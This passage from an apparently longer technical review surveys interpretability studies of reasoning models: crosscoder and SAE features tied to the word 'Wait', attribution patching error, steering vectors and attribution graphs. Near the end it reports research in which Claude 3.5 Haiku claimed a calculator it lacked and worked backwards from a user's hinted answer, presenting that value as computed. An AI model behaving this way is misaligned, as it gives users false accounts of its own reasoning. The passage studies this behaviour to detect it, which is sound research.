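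It is also unclear how far the verdict applies to the 46 features of Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE on the same distilled Llama model, but chose features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Of these, 77 percent responded to inserted tokens when the reasoning text was about mathematics, and 59 percent when it was about general questions. Gemini's verdicts were least confident for this SAE. It classed 14 of the 20 mathematics features as confounds with high confidence, compared with nearly all the features in most other configurations. Galichin and colleagues published their paper in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, two months after the criticism first appeared online, but do not discuss it. The keyword baseline of Fang and colleagues partly answers the objection by suggesting that some features do more than insert a few words, but it too concerns outputs.

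Running the injection test on the 46 features themselves would take about an hour on one GPU per configuration, by Ma and colleagues' figures. For hesitation tokens, researchers can also avoid the problem by studying features that are active before the model writes "Wait", since these cannot be responding to that occurrence of the word. Troitskii and colleagues looked for crosscoder features at that point.

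## What comes before "Wait" in a distilled Llama model

Two studies from 2025 examine DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shortly before it writes "Wait". Troitskii and colleagues scored 32,768 crosscoder features at the last token before "Wait" by their effect on the word's probability. Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked about ten tokens earlier and found a single direction that makes the model backtrack. Both groups also ran the distilled model's base, Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely if ever backtracks. Comparing the two models can suggest whether distillation created the signals that lead to "Wait" or repurposed existing ones.

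### Crosscoders that span two models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, made the same kind of comparison with distilled Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one crosscoder on each distilled model together with its base. Such a crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text. Each feature has a single activation but writes two directions, $d_B$ in the base model and $d_R$ in the reasoning model. The lengths of these directions indicate where the feature matters:

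$$\text{share} = \frac{\|d_R\|}{\|d_B\|+\|d_R\|}.$$

A feature that is equally strong in both models has a share of 0.5, and one that only the reasoning model has should have a share near 1. Baek and Tegmark found that some features with shares near 1 were active where the model's output includes doubts about earlier steps, often around the word "wait".

To test whether such features have an effect, they took the features active on "Wait," with a share above 0.5, selected those active most often, and set them all to zero together. The score of "Wait" fell clearly in the distilled model and hardly moved in the base model. Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected, because a share above 0.5 means that a feature's vector is longer in the distilled model, so the ablation removes more there. Baek and Tegmark also don't report ablating the same number of equally active random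 features.

They also steered with single features. One made a distilled model check "What is 5-1?" over and over, and another made it accept the pattern in 16, 32, 48 without its usual recheck. These are isolated examples, but they suggested that a crosscoder could find features that affect how long a model deliberates. Troitskii and colleagues searched for such features more systematically by scoring every feature in the dictionary against the same outcome.

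### Scoring every feature against "Wait"

Their crosscoder reads the residual stream after layer 15, about halfway through the 32 layers of the two Llama models. They collected 620 traces in which the distilled model wrote "wait" and cut each one off just before the first occurrence. At that point they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell the word, capitalised or not. Call this sum $M(h)$, where $h$ is the residual stream at the last remaining token. If feature $j$ has activation $f_j$ and writes the direction $v_j$ in the reasoning model, setting it to zero removes $f_j v_j$ from the stream. Its exact effect is

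$$m_j = M(h) - M(h - f_j v_j).$$

A positive $m_j$ means that the feature was raising the probability of "wait". Measuring this for every feature takes 32,769 forward passes per trace, or about 20 million for the whole set. Troitskii and colleagues used a gradient instead. For a small change, $M$ is nearly a straight line, so

$$M(h - f_j v_j) \approx M(h) - f_j\, v_j\cdot\nabla M(h),$$

and subtracting this from $M(h)$ gives the estimate

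$$\hat m_j = f_j\,\bigl(v_j\cdot\nabla M(h)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla M(h)$ is the same for all features, so one forward and one backward pass give the scores for the entire dictionary. Troitskii and colleagues averaged these scores over the traces.

This is a form of attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching. Nanda's version uses the difference between a component's activations on two prompts in place of $f_j v_j$. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The post recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then testing them with slower methods.

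Estimating the effects of crosscoder features saves fewer than 20 million forward passes, because an inactive feature has zero effect and needs no pass. If about 100 features are active on a typical token, as in some other crosscoders, measuring every effect exactly would take around 62,000 passes on prompts that end at "wait". That is feasible for a model of this size, and it would have shown how accurate the estimates were.

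All 620 traces end where the model wrote "wait", so the scores show only which features pushed toward or against the word at those points. Explaining why the model backtracks at some points and not others would require knowing whether the same features are less active where it could have backtracked but continued.

### How wrong the gradient can be

A small example shows why the straight-line approximation fails. Suppose that the probability of "Wait" depends on one number $s$, its logit, through the logistic curve

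$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose also that a feature adds 2 to the logit. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient estimate of the feature's effect is $2p(1-p)$. The true effect is the drop in probability when the logit falls by 2. The last column adds a correction, explained below, for the bend of the curve.

| Logit with the feature active | Probability of "Wait" | True effect | Gradient estimate | Estimate with correction |
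|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.069 |

At a logit of 0, the estimate is about a third too large. At a logit of 4, the probability curve is almost flat, so the gradient estimate leaves out most of the drop in probability when the logit falls back to 2. The true effects at −2 and 4 are equal, but the estimates differ by a factor of six. A feature's rank can therefore depend on how likely "Wait" already was in the traces where the feature was active. Scoring the logit instead of the probability would remove the error in this example, since the feature always adds 2 to the logit. For a similar reason, Nanda prefers to measure differences between logits.

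In a real network the logit is not a straight-line function of the activation either. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a change $\delta$ in an activation as

$$M(h+\delta)-M(h)-\nabla M(h)\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They found that most of the bend comes from the layers after the component, and that the component's own activation function is a poor guide to it. Across three models, the bend through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local one, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For a feature written at layer 15, the estimate has to hold through the whole upper half of the network.

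Computing the first term on the right takes one extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate. Their more accurate version splits the change into several steps and corrects each one. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, among other models. The figures below are average errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task for Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient estimate | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
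|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right one of two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a larger two-digit number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on two of the tasks and barely helps on the third, where higher-order terms must account for most of the error. A single correction can overshoot, as it does in the first row of the logistic example. In a 410-million-parameter model, a single correction raised the error on the name task from 22 to 47 percent, and five steps brought the error down to 18 percent.

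These experiments patch attention heads on short prompts, and the effects of dictionary features may be easier to estimate with gradients. According to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), gradient estimates for SAE features are generally good but sometimes too small. Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small changes, such as to the output of one head, but bad for changes to a whole residual stream, and one feature's contribution is usually a small change.

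The worst problem for a shortlist is effects that the gradient misses altogether. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. An attention weight may be saturated, so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in its input barely moves it, although the full change would move it a lot. Or a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −0.99, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component drops far down the list. Kramár and colleagues advise running real patches on the highest-ranked components and provide a statistical test for large effects among the rest.

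Averaging over many traces doesn't necessarily cancel the errors in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign from one prompt to the next. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. Because the errors recur, a few exact measurements can help correct the remaining estimates. On factual completion in two Qwen models, a correction learned this way cut the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75 to 79 percent.

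Troitskii and colleagues report neither exact ablations nor corrections of this kind. The features on their shortlist are plausible candidates, but the order is uncertain and the list may be missing some important features.

### What the hundred features do

The shortlist contains the 50 features with the highest average scores and the 50 with the lowest. Troitskii and colleagues interpreted each feature by reading the passages on which it was most active. The top features were mostly active on the hesitation tokens "wait" and "But" themselves. The bottom features were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of a trace, another on final answers to mathematics problems, and others where the model was starting over.

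The researchers also inserted each feature's direction into a separate run of the model, with a prompt to continue a pattern of repeated words, and measured the next-token probabilities. On average, the top features promoted "Wait" and its variants even on this prompt. The bottom features showed no clear pattern. Many of the top features are therefore probably close to the output and raise the probability of the word regardless of the reason for writing it. Troitskii and colleagues reach a similar view from their steering results.

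They steered with all 100 features on a single prompt, the problem about three primes that add up to 100. Starting at the token before the first "wait", they added each feature's direction at ten strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and generated up to 200 tokens. The printed examples, mostly from bottom features, show several kinds of change. With one feature, the model returned to its initial approach, and with another it repeatedly wrote that it did not know. Adding a third feature made the model conclude, while subtracting it made the model try again. With a fourth, the model drifted from the problem to half-remembered news. Adding a top feature often produced strings such as "WaitWait", while subtracting one made "wait" disappear.

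For all the features, Troitskii and colleagues counted the characters before the next "wait" in each continuation. Adding bottom features lengthened this gap considerably, as expected from their scores. Adding top features also lengthened it slightly on average, although it should have shortened it. They attribute this to excessive steering. In at least two of the printed examples, the continuation opens with "Wait" even though a bottom feature was added at a strength of 1.25.

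Excessive steering is a likely explanation, since a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the residual stream. If a feature's direction is orthogonal to the current activation, a strength of 1.5 produces a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the feature and only 0.55 to the original activation. Even the smallest strength tested, 0.5, adds a vector half as long as the stream. The score measures the effect of removing a feature's ordinary contribution at one token, which is a much smaller change. Such strong and prolonged steering is therefore a poor check on the score, even when its effect has the sign the score predicts.

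Troitskii and colleagues also ran a larger test on 100 MATH500 problems, drawn from those on which the model's response contained "wait". The model had solved 81 of the 100. The researchers then steered it with one of four features at a strength of 1.5, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout degraded the text.

| Feature added | Group | Problems solved | Median change in length |
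|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81% | |
| 188 | Bottom | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Bottom | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Bottom | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Top | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points, so the first three features made no detectable difference to accuracy. The fall to 61 percent is too large to be chance. All four features made the responses longer, including the three selected for suppressing "wait". A random direction of the same magnitude might also do that, since a disrupted model needs extra text to recover, but the study didn't test this. An automated judge also rated how well each steered response showed the intended behaviour, on a scale of 1 to 100. The average ratings ranged from 31 to 83, and the researchers thought they were too low.

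Troitskii and colleagues classified the 100 features by model, using the relative lengths of each feature's two directions. None of the top features belonged only to the base model, and more bottom features than top ones seemed to belong only to the reasoning model. They tentatively conclude that training added many new features for suppressing "wait" as well as for promoting it, but warn readers to take the classification "with a grain of salt".

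The warning refers to work by Minder and colleagues on crosscoders of exactly this type. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the training penalty can make a shared feature look new. For each feature the penalty is

$$\lambda f_j\bigl(\|d_B\|+\|d_R\|\bigr).$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, its true contribution has length 1 in the reasoning model and 0.08 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. As in Ma and colleagues' argument about sparse codes, the penalty shortens each length by λ/2 and sets any length below λ/2 to zero. The two directions then have lengths 0.9 and 0, so the feature appears to be absent from the base model even though it is weakly present there. A crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two, one for each model, because the penalty is the same either way.

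Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that most of the supposedly chat-only features showed one or both problems. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, without penalising the lengths, largely avoided them. The problems also affect Baek and Tegmark's shares. They do not affect Troitskii and colleagues' scores, which use only the reasoning model's directions, but they do mean that Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder cannot reliably show what training added.

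### A direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues used labelled examples instead of a learned dictionary to study that question. They built on *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 traces by behaviour, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour, that paper took the difference between the mean activation over the labelled passages, each with the token just before it, and the mean over the whole traces.

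Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer using attribution patching, which estimates how much adding each layer's vector just before the behaviour would change the next-token probabilities. They describe this score as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between an output and itself has zero gradient, so the published scores presumably use some other reference. For the distilled Llama model, they chose layer 12 for all the behaviours they steered. They ignored high scores in the earliest layers because the vectors there resembled the embeddings of particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector produced more backtracking and subtracting it produced less, with similar results for uncertainty.

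Because these averages include the backtracking sentences themselves, the vector may partly reflect the presence of the word "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues avoided this by moving the window back. Their Alignment Forum post describes a five-token window that starts 12 tokens before the backtracking sentence and usually includes the beginning of the previous sentence. At layer 10 of the distilled model, windows in this range gave more effective vectors than the other positions they tried, including the backtracking sentence itself. Whatever the direction represents, it seems to be present in the network's activations about a sentence before the model visibly backtracks.

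They then ran the base model on the same traces, which a reasoning model had written, and computed the vector from the base model's activations. The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but the two models share most of their training, and both vectors were computed from the same words at the same positions. Many other difference-in-means vectors would probably be about as similar between the two models.

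The steering result is more informative. Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model at layer 10 and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the vector | Effect in the distilled model | Effect in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | More hesitation words | None |
| Distilled model | More hesitation words, to a similar extent | None |

They infer that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that distillation taught the model to act on it. A later section describes evidence for this idea of repurposing from a different method, an attribution graph for a distilled Qwen model.

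A floor effect could also contribute to the empty column. Adding 2 to the logit of "Wait" raises a probability of 2 percent to about 13 percent, but it raises a probability of 0.001 percent only to about 0.007 percent. In the second case, a count of words in the output would show no change, even though the logit had risen by the same amount. Measuring the logit of "Wait" in the steered base model would separate the two explanations. Baek and Tegmark measured logits in their Qwen models and saw no change in the base model, although their choice of features made a change there less likely.

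### Is it more than a "Wait" detector?

Ward and colleagues compared the base model's backtracking vector with five other interventions on the distilled model. Three added the average activation, random noise, or a multiple of the activation itself. The other two added vectors computed in the same way for deducing and for restating the problem. The backtracking vector clearly produced more "wait" than any of these. The last two controls are the most useful because they show that fitting a vector to labelled sentences is not enough to produce backtracking. A vector computed from shuffled backtracking labels would have been an even closer control.

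Noise alone also made "wait" somewhat more common, apparently in otherwise coherent text. Ward and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the distilled model reconsiders when its internal state is disturbed. If so, some of the effect of any strong steering would come from the disturbance.

To see whether their vector simply raises the score of "wait", they multiplied it by the matrix that gives token scores, as Fang and colleagues did when choosing features. This technique is known as the logit lens. If $u_t$ is the row of the matrix for token $t$, and $B$ is the set of tokens containing "wait" or "but", they calculated

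$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} u_t\cdot v.$$

The base model's vector at layer 10 did not appreciably raise these tokens' scores. Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer 10 vector therefore differs from the top features of Troitskii and colleagues, most of which seem to raise the score of "Wait" fairly directly.

The logit lens only rules out a direct effect of the direction on the score for "wait", though. Later layers can still use the direction to raise that score, and to some extent they must, since the word appears. The lens also doesn't show what activates the direction. It might respond to stock phrases that tend to come one sentence before a backtrack, which would be a version of the lexical problem that affects SAE features. Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

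When they used the direction as a probe on unsteered traces, it was active almost everywhere, including places where the model did not backtrack, and it was absent at some backtracks. So the direction can produce backtracking but is a poor predictor of when it will occur. They suggest that the direction may be one of several signals the model combines, which would also explain why steering with it works only at moderate strengths. If so, ablating it would remove only part of the model's ordinary backtracking. The reported experiments add the direction but never remove it, so it is unknown whether backtracking requires it.

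The word count is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. Ward and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o's labels at several steering strengths.

| Steering strength | Sentences with "wait" that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking | Backtracking sentences that contained "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 48% | 63% |

At the higher strengths, GPT-4o labelled more than half of the sentences with "wait" as something other than backtracks, so counting the word probably exaggerates the effect there. However, the researchers themselves judged about 83 percent of the sentences flagged by the keyword to be true backtracks, and they thought GPT-4o had given some of these other labels, such as uncertainty.

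Neither study tests the other's candidates. If the two studies describe stages of one process, adding the layer-10 direction should increase the activation of the top crosscoder features at layer 15, and holding those features at their usual values should block some of the effect on "wait". Both studies used the same two models and give enough detail for someone to try this.

### What the base model can do when steered

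Ward and colleagues present their result as proof that the base model contains at least one useful representation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests a much stronger claim, that a base model can already carry out the separate steps of reasoning and lacks only the ability to judge when to use them. If so, the base model should reason well when the timing of those steps is supplied from outside.

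They first trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 15 features each, on activations averaged over whole sentences of a reasoning model's traces. Each feature served as a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each category, they then trained a vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's next token when added about 37 percent of the way through the network. In the hybrid, the base model generates the text while the reasoning model runs alongside. When the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE assigns a category based on the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model.

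The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. The table shows four of the nine pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts succeed.

| Base model | Reasoning model | MATH500: base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
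| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids closed 76 percent of the gap for the four ORZ pairs and, according to the paper, 11 percent for distilled models. The 11 percent average appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without it, the four distilled pairs average about 8 percent. The two 32-billion-parameter pairs are the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have nearly equal gaps.

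Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the ORZ pairs. The full method closed about 77 percent of the gap, while steering with randomly chosen categories closed 20 to 28 percent. Random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, so both the categories and the vectors carry information. The hybrid still depends a good deal on the reasoning model, because its disagreements with the base model determine where to steer and its tokens were the training target for the vectors. But steering affected only 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the ORZ hybrids, and the base model generated the rest without it.

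For the Llama pair, steering produced essentially no overall improvement. The hybrid did slightly better than the base model on MATH500 and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks, even with steering on 12 to 18 percent of tokens. By this test, the title's claim that base models know how to reason fails for the pair in which Ward and colleagues found their direction. The two findings are compatible because Ward and colleagues showed that the base model's activations contain a signal that the distilled model can use, but the base model did not use it in their experiments. Venhoff and colleagues' method requires the base model itself to respond to steering.

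They conclude that distillation gives a model new reasoning mechanisms, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use those it already has. They acknowledge that their training procedure may instead have failed to find suitable vectors for the distilled pairs. The test measures accuracy on mathematics problems, so it cannot show whether backtracking was one of the missing abilities.

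## Attribution graphs of written reasoning

The studies of "Wait" measured how a feature or direction affects the output, but not what activates it. Attribution graphs are also used to estimate what activates a feature. Each graph covers one prompt and one predicted token, and estimates how much every active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains how to build one. Researchers have since used these graphs to trace how a model derived a step of its working from a hinted answer, and to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones.

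### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the rebuilt MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^k.$$

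JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its error was 21.7 percent.

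Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model, which reproduces the original run exactly. They fix the attention patterns, which set how much each token position takes from each earlier one, and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream at their values from that run. They also add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position. These corrections are the graph's error nodes. An error node contributes to other nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced backwards ends there.

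With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times an effective weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

An edge's weight is the sum of the source's contributions to the target along every route, whether directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

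Suppose a graph for the logit of "Wait" contains one input token, two features and one error node. Feature 1 has an activation of 2. Feature 2 is in a later layer and has an activation of 4.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | Feature 1 | | 2 |
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Error node | Feature 2 | | 1 |
| Feature 1 | Logit of "Wait" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
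| Feature 2 | Logit of "Wait" | 4 × 0.75 | 3 |

The logit is 4. Ablating Feature 1 removes its direct contribution of 1. It also lowers Feature 2 from 4 to 1, which removes another 2.25, so the predicted logit is 0.75. But if Feature 2 has a threshold of 1.5, it switches off and the logit falls to 0. The edges describe the original run, so predictions based on them can fail when a large intervention pushes a feature across its threshold.

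A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the totals are

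$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, Feature 2 has an influence of 0.75. Feature 1 has 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.75 through Feature 2, for a total of 0.81. The error node has 0.19. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel still ranks high.

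Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Single features tend to be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If "Wait" is similar, a search for a single feature that produces it will fail, and the graph will need a group of features. The grouping depends on feature labels, which can be wrong even in simple cases. Working only from example texts, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

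The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. A cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which makes the graph easier to follow. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with transcoders that each cover a single layer. But if the original model repeats the computation layer by layer, the shorter path misdescribes it. Researchers can also build graphs from neurons, without a transcoder, as discussed in a later section.

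### How well the graphs match the model

The hardest test for a replacement model is to run without error nodes. In this test, the most likely next token from the 18-layer model's replacement matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

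Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. In the small example it is 0.81. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, then averages these shares with more weight on influential nodes. In the same example it is 0.93. For one real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score 0.80. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. So even for this short and formulaic sentence, with the best dictionary, about two fifths of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Pruning leaves out more of the computation. In another example, the default setting kept 55 nodes with a completeness score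 of 0.70, while a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87.

Neither score shows whether the original model uses the same mechanism. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence given by the graph was 0.72. This is encouraging, but the researchers explain that part of the agreement is automatic. They kept attention patterns frozen during the ablations too, which almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next one matches the graph, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

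Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is therefore more reliable than a claim about a long chain of features.

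Tests on individual prompts can still be persuasive. The graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph predicts. The new last digit also matches 9 + 9 = 18, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the exact result.

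These tests also favour a positive outcome. Setting a group of features to zero often has little effect on the output, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

### What the graphs leave out

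Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model attended to a particular position, though it includes the information carried from there. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind, and backtracking could easily be one of them. If a model writes "Wait" because a new result contradicts a line 2,000 tokens earlier, the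 important step may be attending to that line.

In principle, researchers can trace attention to features as well. The score that makes position $i$ attend to position $j$ is $x_i^{\mathsf T}Mx_j$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix for each attention head. If a dictionary writes each vector as a sum of features, with activations $a_m$ and directions $d_m$ at one position and $b_n$ and $e_n$ at the other, the score splits into pairs:

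$$x_i^{\mathsf T}Mx_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,\bigl(d_m^{\mathsf T}Me_n\bigr).$$

With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions, one for each pair of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few low-dimensional parts of the space in which the head compares the two positions' vectors. A head attends strongly when features at both positions align within one of these parts, so an explanation may need far fewer terms than one for every pair of features.

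Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. To explain why a model did not backtrack after a wrong answer, a researcher might need to know which features kept the hesitation features inactive, but the hesitation features would be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts and including every feature active in either. For backtracking, a researcher could compare a proposed answer that the model reconsidered with a similar one that it accepted.

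### A step derived from a hinted answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on many kinds of prompt. Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, writes its working as part of the answer. Three of the prompts are requests for a calculation.

| Calculation | What Haiku writes | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Correct working | A path that computes the square root of 64 |
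| Cosine of 23423 | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23423, then multiplied by 5, with a user who reports getting 4 by hand | Working that leads to 4, with 0.8 as the cosine | A path that divides the user's 4 by 5 |

Haiku had no calculator, so the text in the second case is false. Lindsey and colleagues think the model guessed, but they accept that it could have calculated the answer in parts of the network that the graph misses.

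In the third case, features for "4" come from the user's hint, and features for "5" come from the question and from the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5. Together they activate features that Lindsey and colleagues label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which in turn activate features that promote the digit 8. The model appears to have worked out which cosine would lead to the user's answer and then presented that value as if it had calculated the cosine. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

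The researchers tested the path by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Every suppression reduced the activity of the groups further along the path. Suppressing the "4 / 5 → 0.8" features or those promoting 8 made a response starting with 8 less likely, and suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8. They had fixed the labels and groups before running these tests. They regard the changes in output as the best evidence, since some changes in later features are automatic.

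They also changed the hint. In the cosine problem, the model's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model computed 8 as the root of 64 every time and gave the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This comparison matters because 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the cosine, which is about 0.755 with the angle in radians. A reader who checked the number might take it for an honest approximation.

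Researchers can show that the hint determines the answer by changing the hint, without looking inside the network. The graph and the suppressions also support, fairly well for this prompt, the claim that the model divides the hinted answer by 5. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also suppressed equally active groups of features outside the path as a control, or swapped features between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues did swap features in another case. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas", Haiku answers "Austin". When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". An equivalent test for the cosine would insert the features of a different hint and check whether the intermediate number changed to match.

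The graph does not explain why the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattery or to the use of hints are responsible, but the cause would lie in the attention patterns, which they had frozen. They also knew what they were looking for, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs account for only a small part of what the model does.

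Later work suggests that motivated reasoning leaves internal signs in other models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one option, and trained probes on the residual stream to recognise when a model was rationalising the hinted answer. The probes worked even when the written reasoning showed little sign of this, and some made their predictions before the model had written any reasoning. A researcher could check far more prompts with such a probe than by reading graphs, but the probe does not identify the steps that produce the behaviour.

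### Telling right steps from wrong ones

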